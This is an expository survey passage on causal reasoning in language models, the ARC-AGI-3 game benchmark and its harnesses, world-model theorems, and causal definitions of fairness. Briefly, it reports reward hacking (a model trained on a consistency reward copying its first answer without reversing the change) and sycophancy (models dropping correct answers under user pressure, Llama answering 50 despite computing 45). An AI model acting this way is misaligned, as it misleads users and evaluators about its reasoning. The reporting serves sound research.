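Checking causal answers usually requires a known correct answer. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a test that doesn't, which they call double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, answers it again with one thing changed, and then answers a third version that reverses the change. If Tom buys four apples at £2 each, for example, he pays £8. Had he bought six, he would have paid £12. If the model then changes the six back to four, it should arrive at £8 again. With Ŷ for the first answer and Ŷ′ for the third, the score is the share of questions for which

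Ŷ = Ŷ′

The first answer doesn't have to be right, because Lin and colleagues want to separate the ability to follow a change through a problem from the ability to solve it. On a well-known set of school maths problems, most of the six small open models they tested were more accurate than consistent, which they attribute to the models having memorised problems. On questions about short computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate.

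Consistency is weak evidence of causal reasoning because nobody checks the middle answer. The model also produces all three answers together, so it can repeat the first one at the end. When Lin and colleagues used consistency as a reward in training, they had to stop early to keep models from learning to do this. In one run that they deliberately continued, a model didn't reverse the change at all but still gave the matching answer. Running the three steps in separate sessions would prevent this copying but take more compute.

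The method is more useful as a filter. The researchers let models try again until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most models' accuracy on maths problems with an added condition, but the results on computer programs were mixed. For the Qwen models, the worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy more than the filter raised it, until the researchers replaced the examples with plain instructions.

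### Training on causal simulators

Real data can supply few correct answers for training, because experiments are expensive and nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) generates the answers with simulators instead. A language model writes a structural causal model as a short computer program, adding one variable at a time, and automatic checks reject programs that contain loops or fail to run.

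Running the program gives the answer to any causal question about it. For an intervention, the computer fixes one variable and calculates the rest. For a counterfactual, it first searches for the chance inputs that would have produced what was observed, then changes the variable and runs the program again with those inputs. Reusing the inputs makes the answer apply to the particular case, such as Anna's headache.

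The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on programs whose variables had meaningless four-letter names. The model attempted questions about programs with two variables, then four, six and eight, and learned at each stage from its own correct solutions. The final test used programs with up to ten variables, and an answer counted as correct only if the model predicted every variable correctly.

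| Model | Meaningless names | Medical programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

Training on meaningless names also helped the model with medical programs, which it had never seen, and with medical systems described in ordinary English. This improvement cannot have come from memorising causal facts, because the training contained none. With the same number of training questions, starting with small programs and working up to larger ones gave better results than training only on the smallest or only on the largest.

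The comparison with GPT-5.5 is only rough, because Astorga and colleagues did not give the two models equal computing resources. All the untrained models they tested did better on the medical programs. This could mean that familiar words help, as in Yu and Zhou's study, or that the medical programs are easier. Astorga and colleagues also caution that their model may not have learned causal mechanisms that hold everywhere. The model always received the complete program, so its task was to work out the consequences of a structure it could read.

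### Holding on to a correct judgement

A model that reaches the right causal conclusion may still abandon it when a user objects. Chang and Geng tested this with 1,000 short stories, each containing a trap such as confounding, reversed cause and effect or Simpson's paradox. After the model answered, they pressed it to reconsider. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all now several generations old.

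The models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 30.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% in a similar test with school maths problems. Chang and Geng conclude that harder reasoning makes models more vulnerable to pressure. But before anyone misled them, the models got more than 90% of the maths problems right and only 33% to 52% of the causal stories. Many of the correct causal answers may have been lucky or uncertain, so some of the switches may have been models giving up guesses rather than conclusions they had reasoned out.

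The maths test has clearer examples of a model overruling itself. In one, Llama calculated that 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 to match a user's hint. When a second language model, which didn't know the correct answer, pointed out the contradiction, Llama corrected itself. The same kind of review was less effective with causal stories. In the strongest version, the reviewer named the likely trap and made the model draw a causal diagram before answering again. This raised Llama's accuracy by 9.7 points and Claude's by 8.0, but lowered GPT-4o's by 2.2. About half of the errors the reviewer detected remained, so recognising confounding did not guarantee that a model could correct for it.

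The measurements also depend on which model grades the responses. When Chang and Geng had GPT-5.2 grade the same responses instead of GPT-4o, the rate at which Claude appeared to abandon correct answers rose from 17.1% to 33.3%.

### What success on these tests shows

The evidence is strongest that models can do causal calculations when they are given the causal structure. *CauSim* tests this directly, and the small model's improvement on unfamiliar programs is hard to explain by recall. The CLadder scores are weaker evidence, because models do almost as well without the diagram. The high scores on CRASS and e-CARE, and the large drop when the familiar words are removed, are also good evidence that models know common causal facts. These studies examine only the models' answers, so they don't show whether a model represents a causal diagram internally, as Othello-GPT represents its board.

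There is much less evidence that language models can find unknown causal structure. Corr2Cause comes closest to testing this, but its problems list every relevant variable and show without error which ones are independent. With real data, someone has to decide what to measure and judge whether a weak correlation is due to chance.

Even a perfect score on Corr2Cause would not be enough for the hospital. Severity, treatment and recovery are all correlated, and holding any one of them fixed leaves the other two correlated. The PC algorithm would therefore keep all three links and could not determine the direction of any of them. The deciding fact is that doctors assess patients before treating them, which a causal parrot could have picked up from text. Without that fact, the hospital would have to experiment, for example by tossing a coin to decide who gets the drug.

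## Working out the rules of unfamiliar games

The language models in these tests of causal reasoning had only the evidence given in each question. They could not run an experiment, as the hospital could by tossing a coin to find out what its drug does. Someone who starts an unfamiliar game has to produce the evidence by pressing a key, watching what moves, guessing a rule and choosing the next move to check the guess. If the game really is new, the player cannot recall its rules, because nobody has written them down. Mistakes are also easier to detect, because a player who has misunderstood how a door works won't get through it.

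### What a player of ARC-AGI-3 sees

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the computer scientist François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, publishes puzzles that test how efficiently people and machines learn something new. In its first two series, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third series, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games.

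The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which shapes it controls or what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough for the player to learn the basics, and later levels combine what it has learned.

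The designers assume only the basic knowledge that objects persist and collide, things fall and bounce, one shape can be inside another, and some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green does not mean "go". The designers also compared the games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

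Only 25 games are public. The foundation keeps the other 110 for scoring, and these are harder and mostly work differently. It has reason to be careful, because Google's Gemini 3 had evidently seen ARC puzzles in training. When the foundation tested the model on the previous series, it used the numbers that stand for colours in ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned them.

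### Scoring by the number of moves

A system could eventually finish many games by trying everything, so the score depends on how many moves it needs. If the system takes a moves to complete a level and the human baseline is h moves, then

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but this cannot make up for levels the system fails to complete. Later levels count for more, so the fifth has five times the weight of the first. Only moves in the game count, so a system can take any amount of time before each one without lowering its score.

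The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. A typical person does not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

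### From 0.50% to 62.7%

When the series appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The original scoring compared systems with the second-best human player. On that scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Under the scoring the foundation adopted in April, Opus 4.6 has the best score of these models, 0.50%.

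OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, even though the foundation had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same type of test in September.

These scores are not strictly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry notes from one move to the next. The foundation did not retest the six earlier models with it because that would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt may account for a little of the rise, but a one-sentence change is unlikely to explain a hundredfold improvement.

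A score of 30% could mean that a model finishes every level but uses nearly twice as many moves as people, or that it plays about as efficiently as people but finishes fewer levels. ARC Prize describes something closer to the second pattern, with leading models usually needing about as many moves as a person once they understand how a game works. The rise in scores therefore seems to come mainly from models working out more of the games.

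### Why the same model scored 99.9%

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the grid, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It keeps any notes the model writes but discards the private reasoning behind each move. When OpenAI examined it in July, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

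The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed for general use. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning from one move to the next and replaces a long history with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI had already shown that these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while cutting the text it generated to about a sixth.

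ARC Prize gave Astra the private games with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, Astra has to reconstruct its understanding of the game from its notes before every move. The 62.7% therefore reflects both how well Astra works out a game and how well it explains the game to a reader with no memory of it. The 99.9% shows that Astra can find the rules of nearly all these games when it can build on its earlier thinking. This is closer to how people took the test, since they could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

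Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is still the right one for comparing it with other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, with Astra's 99.9% instead of the comparable 62.7%.

A harness can also contain part of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such custom harnesses unfair but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. By that standard, Astra's 99.9% is legitimate.

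### Signs of a model, and of practice

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This suggests it needed less evidence than people to find the rules. But the human testers received a bonus for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves, so they had little reason to stop and think before trying something.

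Astra's notes look like a model of the game. They record where objects are, what the controls do and which steps to take next. One note gives the turn, the player's coordinates, whether the player is carrying anything and which way the player is facing. In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. A program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action is a world model in a fairly literal sense. However, Astra's scores with the other two harnesses do not depend on such programs, and notes alone do not show what determined a move.

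How new the games were to the models is less certain. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes, and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did about as well as Anthropic's own Fable 5 and a rival model, Kimi K3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, which looks more like recall than experiment. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same kind, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

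Astra came out later still, so the same doubt applies. If it had practiced on similar games, its score would still mean something, because it had to discover which rules applied in each private game. But the task would be closer to choosing among known mechanics than to inventing a model from nothing. People who have played many video games have a similar advantage. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that the games in its test are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

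### Exploring first and taking the test later

A player can win a game without understanding most of it. For example, a player can open a door by knowing that the blue switch works, without knowing what the red one does. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates learning from testing. In its WorldTest procedure, a system first explores an environment freely, without a goal or score. It then has to answer questions or carry out tasks that it did not know about while exploring.

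Their set of environments, AutumnBench, originally consisted of 43 small grid worlds with three tasks each. In one task, the system has to work out what happened in a hidden part of a sequence of events. In another, it has to reach a given goal. In the third, it has to notice when the rules change. All three depend on the same rules, but a shortcut that works for one may be useless for the others. For example, a system that knows only how to reach the goal may not notice that a plant it never touched has stopped growing.

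The researchers compared 517 people with three leading reasoning models from 2025, and the people did better. Giving the models more computing power helped in some environments but not in others. Those models predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so the result is little evidence of how Astra would do. The format is still useful because it could show whether a model that wins a game has learned the rules in general or only the part it needed to win.

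### Why a capable agent must have a model

Two theorems show what must be true of any agent (a system that chooses actions to achieve something) that performs well enough, rather than testing a particular system.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes good decisions even when somebody changes its environment. Suppose it decides each morning whether to take an umbrella, which is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 50%. We want to find out from its decisions alone how likely it is to rain naturally. Call this probability p. We tell the agent that a machine will make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain is now

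q + (1 − q)p

We raise q until the agent starts taking the umbrella. If that happens at q = 2/7, the chance of rain must then be 50%, so p = 30%. The agent never stated this number, but to switch at the right point for every value of p, it must somehow have taken p into account.

Other changes reveal what causes what. Wet grass is a sign of rain, but not if somebody has turned on the sprinkler. A good agent that knows the sprinkler was on will not treat wet grass as a reason to take an umbrella. If wet grass caused rain, turning on the sprinkler would be an excellent reason to take one. With enough changes of this kind, an observer can work out the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that affects the outcome from the agent's decisions. Richens and Everitt prove that this holds however the agent was designed and trained.

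The proof assumes that the agent responds well to a very wide range of changes and knows which change has taken place. It also assumes that the decision doesn't alter the other things that matter, as taking an umbrella doesn't alter the weather. Finally, it assumes that no single decision is best in all circumstances, because an agent that should always take the umbrella doesn't need to know anything about rain. If the agent's decisions are nearly the best possible, the extracted model is approximately right.

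### A model extracted from choices between goals

Games don't fit this theorem well, because the player's moves change the board. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do affect the environment. This time the agent receives many different goals in a single environment whose rules never change. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

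The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Imagine a lever that opens a door 70% of the time. We ask the agent to do one of two things:

- press the red button, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open at most r times; or
- press the blue button, then pull the lever 100 times and have the door open more than r times.

The agent's first move shows which option it considers more likely to succeed. When r is 69, blue is the better choice because the door has only about a 45% chance of opening at most 69 times, but when r is 70, the chance of at most 70 openings is about 54%, so red is better. The agent switches to red at 70, so the estimate of the lever's chance of opening the door is 70 out of 100. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete table of how the environment changes.

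An imperfect agent gives a rougher estimate. Suppose it is only certain to achieve half the best possible chance of success. It might then choose wrongly when the two options are close, but not when one is more than twice as likely as the other. Its switch in this example could come anywhere from 68 to 72. For goals with up to n steps, and an agent that achieves at least a share 1 − δ of the best possible chance on every goal, the general guarantee is

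|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where p is the true probability of an outcome and p̂ the extracted estimate. The possible error shrinks as the agent becomes able to handle longer goals, and grows as it becomes less reliable.

The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. An agent that has to open the door on its next move needs to know which of two levers is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 70% and 60% or 7% and 6%. This fits the earlier finding that networks can predict legal next moves in Othello without using the full state of the board.

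Richens and colleagues conclude that building a truly general agent requires learning a world model. They add that the model must be encoded in the agent's activations, since these determine its choices. This is true, but "encoded" is a weak requirement. A giant table listing the best action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem, although it would never predict anything. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the environment, not that the agent simulates it before acting.

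*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment and choose partly at random.

### Do the benchmark results meet the conditions?

ARC-AGI-3 meets some of the theorem's conditions. Its games have finitely many states, and winning requires long plans, so the exemption for agents that look only one step ahead doesn't apply. The games are also deterministic, which makes the theorem's result stronger. If every p is 0 or 1, the right-hand side of the formula is zero, and even a mediocre agent would reveal the rules exactly.

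ARC-AGI-3 does not meet the theorem's condition on the range of goals. A player has one goal per level, whereas the theorem needs an agent that does well on every goal up to a certain length, including pointless ones such as opening a door exactly twice. Doing well on a single goal does not prove that an agent has a model, as the ARC Prize Foundation showed by releasing a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. The program would fail if asked to reach a different square. Astra could not replay moves in the private games, so it must have learned a good deal about how they work, but the theorem does not establish how much.

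AutumnBench comes closer, because it sets three different tasks in the same environment, one of which involves a change in the rules. But the theorem requires far more tasks than that. It also applies only to agents that do well, so the models' poor results don't show that they lacked a model of the environment.

A more direct test would be to stop Astra after it had solved a level, then give it new goals in the same game or tell it that one rule had changed. An agent that had learned only a winning route would have to start exploring again, while one with a model of the rules could often plan a new route immediately.

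## University admissions and reoffending scores: what fairness needs beyond statistics

A failed move shows a player that they have misunderstood a game, but nothing comparable corrects a wrong verdict about fairness. The records a system learns from may not show whether a decision was fair, either. The hospital's table of treated and untreated patients was consistent both with the drug helping and with it doing harm. Likewise, a table of decisions about people can be consistent with either a fair or an unfair process behind them.

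### One table, two histories

Suppose a university has two departments. Department A admits 60% of its applicants and Department B admits 20%, and each admits men and women at the same rate. Most of the men apply to A and most of the women to B:

| | Apply to A | Get into A | Apply to B | Get into B | Get in overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 80 | 48 | 20 | 4 | 52 |
| 100 women | 20 | 12 | 80 | 16 | 28 |

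Two different histories could produce the same table. In one, all 200 people chose freely, and more of the women preferred the subject that B teaches. In the other, 60 of the women wanted to study at A, but its staff turned them away before they could apply, so they went to B. Many people would call the result fair if the women chose freely, and almost everyone would call it unfair if A turned them away.

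More records of the same kind would not help, because a million applicants could show the same percentages under either history. Comparing men and women within each department would not help either. Department A's rates look equal partly because the women it turned away never applied. To find the missing information about causes, someone could ask the women where they had wanted to study.

The law often depends on causes in the same way. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that firing someone because of their race is illegal in the United States, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is the same. American employers can also break the law with a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group. According to *PopResume* (2026), a study of software that screens job applications, such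 a case starts with a statistical comparison, often the four-fifths rule, which treats a gap as suspicious if one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. In the example, the women's rate is 54% of the men's. But liability then depends on whether the gap arises through a permissible route, such as a real job requirement.

### The Berkeley records

The example simplifies a real case. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. Bickel and colleagues investigated whether the university had discriminated. In 1975 they reported that admission rates within departments did not differ significantly between the sexes, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. Women had more often applied to departments that were hard to get into. Bickel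 and colleagues concluded that the admissions committee showed no pattern of discrimination and attributed the gap to biases in society.

That conclusion doesn't establish that women had a fair chance to reach the less selective departments. It may not clear the committee either. The statistician William Kruskal objected that a comparison within departments can mislead if something else affects both where people apply and whether they get in.

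To illustrate his point, suppose all 20 women who applied to Department A were well prepared, but only half of the 80 men were. If A admitted 32 of the 40 well-prepared men, 16 of the other 40 men and 12 of the 20 women, it would admit 60% of each sex. Yet well-prepared men would have an 80% chance of admission, compared with only 60% for well-prepared women.

Bhadane and colleagues therefore asked whether the Berkeley figures could have arisen without any department taking sex into account, even if a hidden factor like preparation was at work. They assume that this factor is unrelated to sex in the whole pool of applicants. If a department ignores sex, it would then admit the same share u of all men and of all women if they applied. The share of either sex that applies and gets in cannot exceed u, and the share that applies and is unsuccessful cannot exceed 1 − u. For every department d,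 therefore,

maxₛ P(apply to d and get in | s) + maxₛ P(apply to d and fail | s) ≤ 1

where s is the applicant's sex and each maximum is the larger of the two sexes' shares. For Department A, the sum is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80, so the figures could have arisen without discrimination. A department that attracted 80% of each sex and admitted 90% of its male applicants but 10% of its female ones would reach 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44, which would prove discrimination under these assumptions.

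Data from Berkeley's six largest departments satisfied the condition. The departments may still have been unfair, because a department can favour one sex considerably without exceeding the limit, as in the example of the well-prepared women. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that the available data are not enough to determine whether the departments were fair.

### The COMPAS dispute

The COMPAS program scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 by their risk of reoffending. American courts have used it to inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the figures but used different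 definitions of fairness.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets these definitions out:

- Calibration: people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever group they belong to. For every score s, P(reoffends | score s, black) = P(reoffends | score s, white).
- Predictive parity: people rated high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups. This rate is the positive predictive value, or PPV.
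- Equal error rates: the two groups have the same false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and the same false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders rated low-risk.

Northpointe defended COMPAS by predictive parity, and other critics of ProPublica by calibration. ProPublica had measured error rates. Chouldechova showed that no adjustment to the program could have satisfied everyone, because the quantities are linked by

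FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The formula follows from counting people. Take two groups of 100 with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, and suppose that the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (60%) | 30 | 18 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 50 | 30 |
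| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 20 | 12 |
| All non-reoffenders | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 0.40 | 12/70 = 0.17 |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in the two groups, and the program identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in the group with the higher base rate are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk. To raise the false positive rate in the lower-base-rate group to 0.40 as well, the program would have to rate 28 of that group's 70 non-reoffenders high-risk. Only 18 of the 46 people rated high-risk in that group would then reoffend, so the rating would mean a 39% chance of reoffending there and a 60% chance in the other group.

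In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been equal for both groups, this difference alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants.

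### What the impossibility results leave open

Chouldechova showed that if base rates differ between groups, a score with predictive parity cannot have equal error rates, except in special cases, such as a score that never wrongly rates anyone high-risk. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result about the scores themselves. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, a calibrated score cannot have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and also the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups.

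These theorems don't establish which condition matters most. A court could choose equal error rates and accept that a high-risk rating means different things for different groups. Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, object to calling the results an "impossibility of fairness" because the results rule out only a particular combination of statistics. The theorems also take the base rates as given, so they don't explain why the rates differ or establish whether they are accurate.

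As with the university, whether the score is fair can depend on why the base rates differ. In the example with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, half of each group might actually reoffend, but the police might arrest every reoffender in the first group and only three-fifths in the second. If the records count arrests, the base rates, PPV and error rates would be the same as before. But 20 of the 70 people recorded as non-reoffenders in the second group would have reoffended without being caught, and the score would penalise the first group for being policed more heavily.

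The philosopher Clinton Castro, in *Just Machines*, uses a similar case to argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness. He imagines a risk score that is calibrated only because it uses biased arrests as its measure of crime. A corrected score that tracked actual offending would hardly be less fair, but it would fail the same check because people with equal scores would have different chances of arrest.

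### What would have happened to someone of another sex?

In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues tried to build causes into the definition. They argue that criteria based purely on statistical independence cannot address how unfairness comes about. On their definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. For a man who applied to the university, this requires

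P(Y₍woman₎ = 1 | x, man) = P(Y₍man₎ = 1 | x, man)

where Y = 1 means that he gets in, the subscript is the sex assigned to him in the causal model, and x is everything else known about him. The calculation starts from what x reveals about his background, changes his sex in the model and works out the consequences.

In the simplest diagram of the example, one arrow runs from sex to department and another from department to admission. A man who applied to A has a 60% chance of admission. Assume that everyone who would apply to A as a woman would also apply to A as a man. Of the 80 men who applied to A, 20 would then also have applied there as women, and 60 would have applied to B, where the chance is 20%. As a woman, his chance would therefore be ¼ × 60% + ¾ × 20% = 30%, so the admissions process is not counterfactually fair.

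However, this verdict is the same whether women chose department B or department A turned them away. Bhadane and colleagues show that in the Berkeley setting, the definition implies equal overall admission rates, the comparison that Simpson's paradox had made suspect. Kusner and colleagues anticipated such cases in an appendix, where they allowed some causal paths to count as fair. If the path through department counts as fair, the man's department should stay fixed when the model changes his sex. His chance of admission is then 60% for either sex, and the process passes.

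But it now passes even if department A turned women away, because the diagram has the same arrows in both histories. The diagram can distinguish them only if it shows two paths from sex to department, one through people's preferences and one through A's refusal to take women's applications. Someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable. People could dispute even the path through preferences if schools discouraged girls from taking the subjects A requires.

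A deeper objection is that changing only a person's sex or race may not make sense. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) criticises Pearl's statement that the question in employment discrimination cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race and everything else been equal. It credits the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann with the objection that this treats race as little more than skin colour. Race also affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them, so it may be unclear what "everything else" includes. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that before applying the definition, we have to choose which imagined worlds to consider and how close each is to the real one.

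Pearl also describes a hypothetical experiment that addresses a narrower question and avoids much of this difficulty. Women keep their choice of department but mark "male" on the application form. The change is clearly defined, and a university could try something similar with fictitious applications. This test would detect a committee that favours men, but not a department that had discouraged women from applying.

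### A fictitious world chosen on moral grounds

*What Is Fairness?* (Bothmann, Peters and Bischl, 2022) starts from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. The difficulty is deciding who counts as equal. If two people share a cake, half each may seem fair until we learn that one is starving, or that the cake is a reward and one did twice as much work as the other. Whether the split is fair depends on which differences should matter, and we can't settle that by measuring the two people.

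They write this as t = s(m), where t is how someone treats a person, m is the person's merit for the task, and s is a rule under which t never falls as m rises. In the COMPAS case, m might be the probability that a defendant will reoffend. If society decides that defendants should not bear the consequences of their ethnicity, m becomes the probability that the defendant would reoffend in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where ethnicity has no effect on reoffending, either directly or through things such as a criminal record. Developers would have to approximate data from that world to train a model.

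For the university, this would be a world in which sex doesn't affect where people apply, but the share applying to A could still vary. If women applied as men do now, 52% of each sex would get in. The figure would be 28% if men applied as women do now, and 40% if half of each sex applied to A. These figures assume that the departments keep their admission rates, which A could not do if it ran out of places. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that such baselines lead to different predictions and consider them equally valid for making decisions neutral.

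Their fictitious world removes all effects of a protected attribute, including the effects of free choice. They think that many current laws require this, and they criticise methods that remove only the paths someone considers unfair. *PopResume* gives a different reading of American employment law, under which an employer can defend a disparity that arises from business needs. The disagreement is about norms, so a more accurate causal diagram would not resolve it.

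To judge fairness, a system therefore needs both a causal model of what produced the figures and a norm for evaluating that process, and a statistical metric supplies neither. The system would use the model to work out whether A turned women away, and the norm to judge whether that, or an unequal pattern of free choices, is wrong. It can do without the causal model if its norm concerns only the figures. Someone who believes that men and women should be admitted at equal rates, whatever the reason for a gap, can condemn 52% against 28% without knowing the history. But that belief is itself a norm, and most people care how the gap arose.

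Causal assumptions also introduce new sources of error. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that ideas of fairness that don't match the real causal relationships can lead to bad outcomes. *Causal Humility* (2026) adds that explaining a disparity requires more of the underlying model than describing it does. In the Berkeley case, for example, one plausible hidden factor undermined a conclusion that had seemed secure.

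### Politics, philosophy and the use of metrics

Green and Hu think that the norm has to come from politics. They argue that people trying to be fair have to keep negotiating between competing needs and ideas of the good. A technical definition hides this negotiation, because somebody has already decided what the system is for and which people count as similar. They point out that a judge passing sentence has to consider deterrence, rehabilitation and just punishment as well as the risk of further crimes. Only that risk comes with a score, so introducing COMPAS may shift the balance between these aims without any public debate. They also argue that judges who rely on predictions, even accurate ones, can punish black defendants for the effects of past discrimination.

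This is a good argument about who should decide, but it offers less guidance on what they should decide. If the university's members voted to keep women out of A, the policy would still not be fair. Green and Hu don't hold that every outcome is equally legitimate, though. They take the impossibility results to show that there are no easy answers, and some answers can still be better than others.

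Castro looks for these answers in moral and political philosophy. He argues that calibration, equal false positive rates and counterfactual fairness measure only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of a rule, and not whether the rule itself is fair. He supports this with cases in which the metrics conflict with our judgments of fairness. Suppose a city offers free anger-management counselling to defendants with a high risk of violence, and men reoffend more often than women. An accurate, calibrated score will wrongly select a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women, but these men lose nothing, because they can decline the offer. Now suppose that a high-risk rating means jail, and the city equalises the false positive rates by lowering the threshold for women. This improves the metric by sending some women to jail just to balance the statistics.

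Counterfactual fairness also fails in his example of an internship that requires Spanish. An applicant who failed the language test might have passed if he had grown up in a Hispanic family, so the test violates the definition. Yet the test seems fair if the job really requires Spanish and everyone had the opportunity to learn it.

Castro's examples work better as criticism of the metrics than as a replacement for them. He offers no general theory of fairness, and he expects that people will have to work through questions about it case by case. Developers who need to test a system soon may reasonably ask what to measure in the meantime.

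Metrics can still detect real wrongs. ProPublica's comparison of error rates drew attention to the heavier burden on black defendants, and the gap in Berkeley's admission rates prompted the investigation of its departments. Castro himself regards the metrics as useful heuristics. If a calibrated score has unequal false positive rates, for example, the groups probably differ in some underlying way, and this is a serious concern when the score burdens the group that is already worse off. The choice of metric can also depend on the stakes. Selbst and colleagues suggest that wrongly letting a candidate through an early résumé screen makes only a little extra work for an employer, whereas a false positive in a criminal court can keep someone locked up.

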